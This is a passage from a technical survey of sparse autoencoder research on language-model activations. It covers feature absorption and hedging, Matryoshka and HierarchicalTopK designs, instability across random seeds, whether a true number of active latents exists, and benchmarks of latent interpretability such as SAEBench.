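The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the reconstruction error doesn't depend on δ. But the sum of the activations on "short" is 2 − δ, which is lowest at δ = 1, when latent 1 is off. If 20% of tokens have f₁ alone and 5% have both features, full absorption lowers the average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, before multiplying by λ. If every column is fixed at length one, as in many SAEs, latent 2 must fire at √2, about 1.41, and full absorption lowers the penalty only to 0.27.

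TopK has no L1 penalty, but absorption should still help it reduce reconstruction error, because it frees one of the k places for another latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the TopK SAEs they trained and hundreds of SAEs released by others. In their artificial data, absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength. That feature's latent still fired alongside the specific feature's latent, but much more weakly than it should have.

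They measured absorption across the alphabet as follows:

1. They trained a linear classifier on the full activation vectors to recognise each first letter, and found the latent or latents that best did the same job.
2. They collected the tokens that the classifier got right but on which none of those latents fired.
3. On each of these tokens, they estimated how much every active latent contributed to the model's choice of the correct letter over the others.
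4. They counted an absorption if the most important latent pointed at least slightly in the classifier's direction and its effect clearly exceeded that of any other latent.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the classifier got right. It rose with width and with sparsity. The researchers consider it an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, since later layers have already copied the first letter to another token's position.

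Absorption is easy to miss if one looks only at the texts where a latent fires most strongly. Those texts do begin with S, and "short", on which the latent fails to fire, is not among them. Absorption may also explain why the Einstein latent contained a component for words starting with E.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it mixes some of the other feature into that latent.

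Suppose there is only one latent for the same f₁ and f₂, and its encoder row and dictionary column are the same unit vector. Suppose also that f₁ occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with f₂ on 10%. A latent that points exactly along f₁ makes no error on the first group and an error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10. Tilting it to about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂ gives errors of 0.08 and 0.45, for an average of 0.07. The mixed latent therefore has the lower error, although it adds a little of "short" to the reconstruction of every word beginning with S. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent fires on the same tokens as the pure one.

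Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found this kind of mixing when they trained one-latent SAEs on artificial data with two features. If the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. If they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing. Independent features didn't mix in the latent, though the SAE's learned offset included part of the second feature.

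| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by | The sparsity objective | The reconstruction error |
| Features affected | A general feature and a specific one that implies it | Any correlated features |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

To look for hedging in language models, the team trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the extended and the original versions. If an old latent's decoder column included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature gets its own latent. The team measured how far the old columns moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because it changes the general latent's encoder row but not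 its decoder column.

Hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. L0 had only a small effect in this experiment. In one case, a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages took its largest component from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to them. The measure detects that latents are mixed, but not how much the mixing harms an interpretation. The results suggest that changing the width alone can't solve the problem, because widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

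### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep general latents intact in a wide dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues order the latents and require several prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

x̂_m = b_pre + Σ_{i≤m} z_i d_i

where d_i is the column of latent i. The loss adds up the error of every prefix:

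L = Σ_{m∈M} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux

L_aux is the usual auxiliary loss against dead latents, with weight α. M is the list of prefix sizes (2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in the main experiment). BatchTopK chooses the active latents once from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses those that fall within it.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first, smallest prefix and the "short" latent is only in the last. If "starts with S" fires on "short", the smallest prefix misses only f₂, and its error is 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed "starts with S", the smallest prefix outputs nothing, and its error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the vector perfectly in both cases, so the penalty for absorption comes from the smaller prefixes.

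The team compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the same data order and training settings. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. They had higher reconstruction error than the other designs, but when L0 was high they preserved the language model's predictions about as well. Most of their scores stayed level or improved as the width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse.

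A tenfold fall in absorption is worth two percentage points of variance, but the absorption rate doesn't measure hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that the small prefixes are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge. In the example above, mixing some f₂ into the "starts with S" latent could lower the small prefix's error.

They propose giving each prefix its own weight in the loss. Absorption puts a negative amount of the specific feature into the general latent's encoder row and hedging puts in a positive amount, so the right weight can make the two cancel. In an artificial test with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they set each prefix's weight to a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better probing and less splitting than a standard Matryoshka SAE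 or an ordinary SAE. They also ran two tests of removing one concept without disturbing others, which should give similar results. One also favoured a fraction of about 0.75, but the other favoured higher fractions, and they couldn't explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every group of features, so the method reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### Different seeds, different latents

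The features an SAE learns depend partly on its starting weights, which wouldn't happen if there were one correct dictionary and training found it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set those weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They found this dependence on the seed across three language models, two datasets and several types of SAE. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

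Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width on GPT-2 Small and found that 94% of the latents had a counterpart, far more than the 30% Paulo and Belrose report. Leask and colleagues count a latent as matched if any column in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it, and several latents can share that counterpart. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test, which matches latents one to one and uses the encoder as well as the decoder. The studies also differ in language model and width, so the two percentages don't estimate the same quantity.

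The latents that fail to recur may matter less than you'd expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. However, groups of them occupied low-dimensional subspaces that did recur across seeds, so they weren't just noise.

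Two SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents for the same two-dimensional feature, such as the circle of weekdays. Both can find the plane that contains the circle but divide it along different directions. Each latent then looks specific to its seed, although the plane that the latents represent together is reproducible.

### Does more data settle it?

Training on more data might make SAEs converge on the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with four types of SAE on three language models. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million.

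On most measures, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B needed surprisingly little training data to perform well. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was close to its level at 500 million, and sparse probing was close even at 5 million. Absorption was often lower with less data. The latents took much longer to settle. In the table, a latent has the "same counterpart" if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both pair it with the same latent in the reference SAE. It is "shared" if both matches also have a cosine similarity above 0.7.

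| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Having the same counterpart is a weak test. One latent in the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

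More data made the latents more similar to those of the reference, but the study shows that an SAE can perform well long before its latents are reproducible. The study didn't compare two SAEs that were each trained on 500 million tokens, so we don't know how much agreement is possible. It also didn't vary the seed. In two of the three matched pairs it describes, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, agreement between different seeds could be even lower.

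Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training objective contain the same latents. If several different dictionaries are equally good by that objective, more data does not favor one over another.

### Choosing for a purpose, or constraining the training

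One response is to choose a dictionary that suits the task instead of looking for the correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths, and in their probing experiments the best width varied between datasets. Someone who wants to detect any chemical element needs a general latent, while someone studying how a model tells two elements apart needs specific ones. On this view, the disagreement between seeds isn't a defect either. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

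If different runs find different useful latents, it also makes sense to combine them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) averaged the outputs of SAEs trained from different seeds, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries. Because the joined dictionary keeps duplicate latents, they also tried training each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. Compared with a single SAE with as many latents and similar sparsity, the combinations reconstructed activations better, were more stable across runs, and were better at detecting concepts.

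The pragmatic approach works well when the task provides its own test, such as a classifier's accuracy. It is less useful for finding out what the model represents. If a "starts with S" latent appears at one dictionary width, fails to fire on "short" at another, and splits in two at a third, then finding it in one SAE is weak evidence about whether the model represents "starts with S" as a single feature.

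The alternative is to attribute these results to a fault in the training objective, and improve the objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues argue for this. Their best evidence is that a fairly simple change to the loss cut absorption, which many people had considered a basic limit of SAEs, from 0.49 to 0.05. Gerasimov and colleagues' results also support this view. If the latents that matter most already recur, and the others lie in spaces that recur, then a better method would have something stable to find, though it might have to look for small subspaces instead of single directions.

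Reproducible latents require further constraints. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same valuable latents across training runs or sparsity levels, and proposes additional ways to stabilise them. But a constraint can make latents reproducible without making them correct. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives essentially the same directions every time, and that doesn't make them the model's features. Similarly, a Matryoshka SAE's loss forces it to put general latents before specific ones, so their order isn't evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

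The pragmatic view has more support for current SAEs, since no one has found a width or an amount of data at which they converge on one dictionary. A better objective might still make them converge, and Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. If SAEs trained under different constraints and from different seeds learned the same latents, and intervening on those latents changed the model's behaviour as their descriptions predict, that would be strong evidence for canonical units.

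## Is there a correct number of active latents?

Most researchers have treated L0 as a trade-off with no right answer. Lowering L0 makes explanations shorter but reconstructions worse, so they plot error against L0 and leave the choice to whoever uses the SAE. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty weight, the error changed smoothly with the number of active latents, with no "bump" or "knee". If every activation vector were a sum of about 30 features, one might expect the error to fall steeply up to 30 active latents and then level off. They took the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations, but said that many more experiments would be needed to confirm this.

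Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the data, which they call the true L0. If an SAE's L0 is lower than this, its latents blend correlated features. If it is higher, the SAE can reconstruct the same vectors in many ways, and training tends to settle on one that also blends features. The missing knee isn't strong evidence against this view, because on their account the dictionary changes along the curve. Each point shows the error of a different set of latents, so the curve doesn't show how the error would change if one correct set were used with more or fewer latents active.

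### How a low L0 blends features

The earlier example of hedging had too few latents, but hedging can also occur when every feature has a latent and too few latents can fire on each token. A second example uses the same two perpendicular features of strength 1. As before, f₁ occurs alone on 30% of tokens and both features occur on 10%, but f₂ now also occurs alone on 40%. The SAE has two latents, and TopK allows one to fire per token. As in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof, each latent uses the same unit vector for encoding and decoding, and the SAE has no learned offsets.

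If the latents point exactly along f₁ and f₂, the expected error is 0.10, as before, because the SAE can rebuild only one feature when both are present.

Now tilt the first latent by an angle θ towards f₂. It fires on the tokens with both features, because it now matches them better than the second latent does. Its error is 1 − sin 2θ on those tokens and sin²θ on the tokens with f₁ alone. If q is the probability of f₁ alone and r the probability of both, the expected error is

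q sin²θ + r(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2r/q. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the best angle is about 17 degrees and the error is 0.07, as before. Blending therefore reduces the error even though f₂ has its own latent.

A small tilt always lowers the total error in this example because, near θ = 0, the extra error on tokens with f₁ alone grows with the square of the angle, while the saving on tokens with both features grows in proportion to the angle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of perpendicular features. If some tokens have more than k active features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

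This condition applies to individual tokens, not to the average. In the example, an average of 0.9 features are active, fewer than the one latent TopK allows, yet blending features still improves reconstruction. A TopK SAE may therefore blend features even when k equals the true L0, because some tokens have more features than average. BatchTopK can avoid this by using more latents on tokens with many features and fewer on tokens with few. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran their experiments with BatchTopK and JumpReLU and expect the results to apply to TopK, but the k needed to avoid blending is probably higher for TopK.

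The proof also doesn't fully match the experiments. It requires only that two features sometimes occur together, and the slope it gives always favours a positive blend. The features in the example are negatively correlated, since independent features this common would occur together on 20% of tokens, yet the best latent contains a positive amount of f₂. In the experiments, negatively correlated features produced negative blends, and independent features didn't blend. This is probably because the SAEs in the experiments had learned offsets. An offset can account for a feature's average contribution, so blending then helps only when the features are correlated.

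An L0 above the true value causes trouble for a different reason. If both latents can fire on every token, a dictionary with the directions f₁ − 0.2f₂ and f₂ − 0.2f₁ can reconstruct every vector in the example exactly. A token that contains only f₁ activates both latents, at strengths of 1.04 and 0.21. The correct dictionary also has zero reconstruction error, so minimising that error does not favour it over the incorrect one.

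### Experiments with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from features they had chosen and could compare with the latents. Their smallest data set had five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average (a true L0 of 2). One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly.

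They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK permits because it fixes only the average L0. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature, but nothing of one another. When they made the correlations negative, the four latents took on a negative amount of the shared feature instead. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect something similar in language models, where a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

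The main experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 and 50 latents learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, and those for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents also blended features, but many were still correct.

The researchers also built an SAE by hand from the 50 true features and allowed it five active latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the same L0. Anyone who compared the two on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier would choose the SAE with the wrong latents. This weakens the comparisons of non-linearities from 2024, many of which used L0 values between 16 and 150. If the true L0 was higher than that, a lower error may partly mean that an SAE was better at blending features.

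How L0 changes during training also matters. When the researchers lowered L0 gradually from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. This favours recipes that begin with many active latents, such as Anthropic's 2025 recipe for JumpReLU. On the same toy data, SAEs trained with a version of that recipe ended up near an L0 of 11 for a wide range of penalty weights.

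The correct L0 depends on the width of the dictionary. In one test, the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features. Ideally, it would represent the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average, and its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6. At that L0, they still contained some of the features that had no latent of their own, because the dictionary was too narrow.

### Detecting a wrong L0 without knowing the features

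Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the dictionary. If many latents have taken on some of the same feature, their directions should be more alike. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary columns:

c_dec = (2 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i<j} |cos(d_i, d_j)|

Here n is the width and d_i is the column of latent i. If two perpendicular latents each tilt 17 degrees towards the same third feature, their similarity rises from 0 to about 0.08. On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the researchers put the features in only 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap.

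The measure relies on the correct directions being nearly perpendicular. A language model might represent commas and periods with similar directions, in which case the dictionary with the lowest c_dec needn't be the correct one. Absorption also makes columns more alike and gets worse as L0 falls, so high similarity at low L0 could come from absorption as well as hedging.

### Results from Gemma and Llama

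The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, varying L0 and using 500 million tokens for each SAE. They then tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec was high at low L0 and nearly flat over a long range of higher L0, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, c_dec rose sharply as L0 dropped below about 200, and probing accuracy peaked at about the same L0.

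Layer 12 of Gemma gave similar results: c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds let each latent stay near its own best firing rate.

They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Most of the publicly released SAEs they looked at had an L0 below 100, and SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, recommends a range of 50 to 150. They also suspect, but haven't tested, that a low L0 explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs. If a latent blends dogs, cats, birds and fish, strengthening it pushes the model towards a combination that never occurs in its training data.

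The agreement between c_dec and probing is good evidence that latents deteriorate below an L0 of about 200 in these layers, but weaker evidence that about 200 features are active. Probing accuracy could peak at an intermediate L0 even if there were no true L0, because an SAE with very few active latents misses concepts and an SAE with very many has latents that fire on irrelevant tokens.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the measure is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one, and that it agrees less well with probing results at high L0. They studied only a few layers and only features that lie along single directions. They recommend using the measure alongside other tests where those exist. It may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, which often have no labelled concepts to probe.

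### Does a language model have one true L0?

In the toy data, a feature is either present or absent. If features in a language model range from strong to barely detectable, the number active on a token depends on how strong a feature must be to count. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, ran into this problem when estimating the number of active features. On artificial data, counting every non-zero coefficient in a sparse decomposition overestimated the number. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one gave a better estimate. Under this measure, three features with strengths of 2, 1 and 1 count as two.

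A related measure, which also penalises what the decomposition fails to reconstruct, was more stable. On artificial data, both measures followed the true number up to about 20 and then levelled off. The estimates for token embeddings, the vectors that enter a language model's first layer, were within this reliable range. Across the layers of BERT, an older language model, activations appeared sparsest at the beginning and end. If that holds elsewhere, the best L0 should differ between layers. But because the measures level off near 20, we can't use them to check whether an L0 of 200 is right for the middle layers of Gemma.

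The best L0 may also differ between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly training inputs projected onto the dictionary columns of their SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma. Blending should make these projections larger in both the positive and negative directions, and they were widely spread at L0 values of 10 and 2,000. At 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group was large. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This is a problem for BatchTopK in particular, since it uses a single threshold for all latents.

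The 25-latent experiment also raises the possibility that the true L0 depends on the width of the dictionary, and not only on the language model. Researchers generally assume that a model has many more features than an SAE has latents. An L0 of 200 might then be right for 32,768 latents but too low for a million, so anyone who widens a dictionary would need to search for the right L0 again.

Part of an activation vector may not have a sparse decomposition. In some models, a few entries of the vector are so large that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that each SAE rebuilds this component from a different set of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most in one training run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. When the researchers removed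 the component before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Latents that rebuild this component count towards L0, but their number doesn't correspond to a number of features. In a model with massive activations, it would be safer to remove the component before looking for the best L0.

The answer is also less clear with richer artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated vectors from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and a true L0 of 34. They trained several types of SAE with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none learned perfect latents. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best even though they reconstructed the vectors poorly. L0 affected the balance between precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall,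 the share of a feature's occurrences that it detects. So when an SAE has far fewer latents than there are features, even a well-chosen L0 leaves a trade-off between missing a feature and detecting it where it is absent.

*SynthSAEBench* comes from the same two researchers, but other toy studies from 2026 bear on parts of their argument. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) supports the claim that too high an L0 does harm. It describes TopK SAEs with 128 latents trained on a small network that squeezes 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well, and the last column shows how many of those had a closely matching latent:

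| k | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAE with the lowest error was the worst at finding the features. If each feature was present on 5% of inputs, as the study's sparsity setting implies, an average of 1.6 were active and about 98% of inputs had four or fewer. TopK therefore worked with a k well above the average and large enough for almost every input, which agrees with the condition in the proof. These results don't include any k below four, so they don't show whether a low L0 blends features.

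*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives less reason to hope that tuning sparsity will fix SAEs. None of its 200 SAEs recovered all 256 artificial features, and none had a latent that met the study's definition of two merged features. Recovery was best at an intermediate L1 penalty, where an average of only 23 features had a close match. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the median similarity between features and their best-matching latents from 0.57 to 0.71. Hedging could still be involved, because a latent can contain small amounts of many features without being a clean merger of two. But these SAEs are a poor test of what happens when L0 is too low, because their L1 penalty also causes shrinkage and nearly half their latents were active even under the strongest penalty.

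The evidence that too low an L0 makes latents blend features is stronger than the evidence for a single correct L0. Under simple assumptions, minimizing reconstruction error leads to blending. Blending also appears in controlled experiments, and signs of it in language models coincide with worse probing results. These findings don't establish that a language model uses a definite number of features on an average token, or that one L0 suits every latent.

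### Training for several values of L0

Instead of choosing a single L0, researchers can train an SAE at several at once. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK, which adds the reconstruction errors at two values of k, might reduce blending. In one informal experiment, the data had 20 features and a true L0 of 5, and the SAE was trained at L0 values of 4 and 8. The latents still blended features when both errors had equal weight. When the error at 8 had 20 times the weight of the error at 4, the SAE learned every feature correctly, although neither value matched the true L0. The higher L0 reduces the pressure to blend, and the lower one rules out many of the wrong solutions that a high L0 allows. The researcher still has to choose both values and the weight.

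Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, extend this to every value up to a maximum K. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the latents on each token and measures the error using only the strongest, then the strongest two, and so on:

L = (1/K) Σ_{j=1}^{K} ‖x − x̂_j‖²

where x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents. Unlike in a Matryoshka SAE, the order of the latents depends on the token. Calculating the error at every eighth value of j worked just as well.

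On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a single SAE with 65,536 latents and a K of 128 reconstructed vectors at least as well as SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 as at 32, while ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs became less interpretable as k rose from 32 to 128.

That last result seems to conflict with the idea of a true L0 near 200, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing in the same layer improved as L0 rose towards that value. But the two measures test different things, and a latent that fires rarely may be easy to describe even if its direction contains parts of several features. If the true L0 of this layer is about 200, every value of k used to train HierarchicalTopK was too low, and each term of its loss rewards some blending of features. Since the method was judged on reconstruction and automated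 descriptions, we don't know whether it learned the right directions.

### Setting L0 for each input

Other methods let the number of active latents depend on the input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe on the activation vector to estimate how complex a text is, then uses the estimate to set k. More complex texts get more latents, and a single training run replaces a search over several values of k. However, a text's complexity may be a poor guide to how many features are active in the model.

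Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, instead train a small network to choose the number that helps reconstruction most:

k̂ = k_max · σ(MLP(x))

The function σ outputs a value between 0 and 1, so k̂ lies between zero and a chosen maximum, k_max. An ordinary TopK step has no useful gradient with respect to k, so during most of training each latent gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k̂. Late in training, the researchers freeze the small network and switch to an ordinary TopK with k̂ rounded to a whole number. The switch prevents the SAE from storing information in latents with tiny weights.

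Stępień and colleagues argue that this is better than BatchTopK, where a token gets more latents whenever it has many high activations, even if some are redundant. But without a limit, their small network would tend to turn on as many latents as it could, so they penalise it when the average k̂ approaches or exceeds a target that the researcher sets. The method learns how to share out the active latents between inputs, but not how many there should be on average. Zhuo and colleagues' method doesn't learn the number either. It shares a fixed number of active latents between layers, ranking them by activation multiplied by the length of everything the latent writes to later layers, so that a latent with a small activation but a large effect can still be chosen.

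*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) proposes a way to choose the number of active latents without setting a target. If the active features are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of an activation vector is roughly the sum of their squared strengths. For strengths of 3, 2 and 1, that is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The SAE can therefore add latents, strongest first, until their squared activations add up to roughly the squared length of the vector. On GPT-2, this method did as well as or better than TopK and BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the loss has an extra setting that may influence L0, and that the resulting L0 seems much higher than most people would find practical. They also doubt that description length, a criterion from information theory, can select L0 at a given width, because this criterion requires SAEs with nearly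 equal reconstruction error.

Their own automatic method uses c_dec. It starts with a high L0, changes it slightly every 100 training steps, and checks whether c_dec has gone up or down. A small bias towards lower L0 keeps the search moving through the flat part of the curve. The method worked very well on toy data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0 and the search can easily make L0 too low, which may damage the latents permanently.

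## Do the settings that score better give more interpretable latents?

An SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately than another at the same L0 and still have latents that are harder to understand or less useful. Researchers have therefore also tested the latents directly, by describing them, comparing them with known concepts and intervening on them. These tests often favour different settings, partly because they measure different ways a latent can be explanatory.

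### OpenAI's tests of latent quality

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with various widths and numbers of active latents (k) on GPT-2 Small, and tested the latents in three ways.

Probe loss is the score from the 61 single-latent probing tasks mentioned earlier, which ask, for example, which language a text is in or whether a person is still alive. For each task, it is the lowest loss that a classifier reached with any one latent:

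min over i, w, b of −E[ y ln σ(w·u_i + b) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(w·u_i + b)) ]

Here y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, u_i is the pre-activation of latent i, and σ turns the classifier's output into a probability. A perfect latent scores 0, and if half the examples are positive, a useless one scores about 0.69. On GPT-4, the SAEs scored below the 0.600 obtained by using entries of the activation vector instead of latents. Because the classifier reads pre-activations, it can use values that TopK would set to zero. A good score therefore shows that a latent's direction matches the concept, but the latent may still fail to fire on some of the right tokens.

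The second test concerns descriptions. Gao and colleagues worried that the usual automated interpretability score rewards overly broad descriptions. One unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still scored well. That description has high recall because it covers every firing, but low precision because it also predicts many firings that don't happen.

They used Neuron to Graph (N2G), which takes less compute and so makes it practical to measure both precision and recall. N2G takes up to 16 passages where a latent fires and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace without switching the latent off. This produces token patterns with wildcards, which the team tested on other passages. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97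 and a recall of 0.56. For another, which fired among the digits of dates and codes, the precision was 0.06 and the recall 0.05. N2G can describe only token patterns, so a low score may mean only that the latent responds to meaning instead of wording.

Ablation sparsity tests the part a latent plays in the model's computation. The team removed one latent at a time and recorded how the model's score for every token in its vocabulary changed, over 16 positions. If Δ_j is one of these N changes, after subtracting the median change at its position, the measure is

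(Σ|Δ_j|)² / (N Σ Δ_j²)

This measure equals 0.25 if only one of four changes is non-zero, and 1 if all four are the same size. A low value means the latent affects few tokens. The SAE latents scored 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.60 for single entries of the activation vector and about 0.64 for random effects. A latent with narrow effects seems to do something specific, though people can't necessarily understand it.

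Wider SAEs generally did better on all three measures, but increasing k had mixed effects. Anthropic's informal research notes of June 2024 give the best ranges in the table for probing and ablation.

| Measure | Sense of explanatory content | Effect of raising k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe loss | Matches a known concept | Better at first, best at 64–128 |
| N2G patterns | People can describe it | Worse |
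| Ablation sparsity | Plays a part in the computation | Better at first, best at 128–256 |

A plausible reason is that an SAE with few active latents favours latents tied to specific wording, which are easy to describe, while a larger k also allows broader concepts. The same disagreement appeared between layers with the SAE settings fixed. Token patterns described early-layer latents better than later-layer ones, but the later-layer latents did better at probing and had narrower effects.

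All these trends broke down at k = 512, as the scaling laws did. Probing and ablation sparsity got worse, while the N2G scores of the narrowest SAE improved. That SAE had 2,048 latents, so the average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens, and many fired on far more. A pattern that matches every token describes such a latent fairly well without explaining anything about it.

Gao and colleagues also tested how well descriptions of the latents could stand in for their actual activations. They calculated each latent's activations from its N2G patterns alone, used those to rebuild the activation vector, and put it back into GPT-2 Small. This preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, and wide SAEs with a small k did best. Even so, they said that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately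 monosemantic.

### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *SAEBench*, training over 200 SAEs and scoring them on eight measures. The SAEs were of seven types: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, a variant of ReLU whose penalty gradually becomes more like a count of active latents. Each was trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, and had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000.

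| Measure | What it tests | Sense of explanatory content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction | None for single latents |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a description which passages activate a latent | People can describe it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent is enough to recognise a labelled concept | Matches a known concept |
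| Absorption | How often first-letter latents fail because other latents have taken over | Matches a known concept |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents removes one concept from a classifier's input | Matches a known concept |
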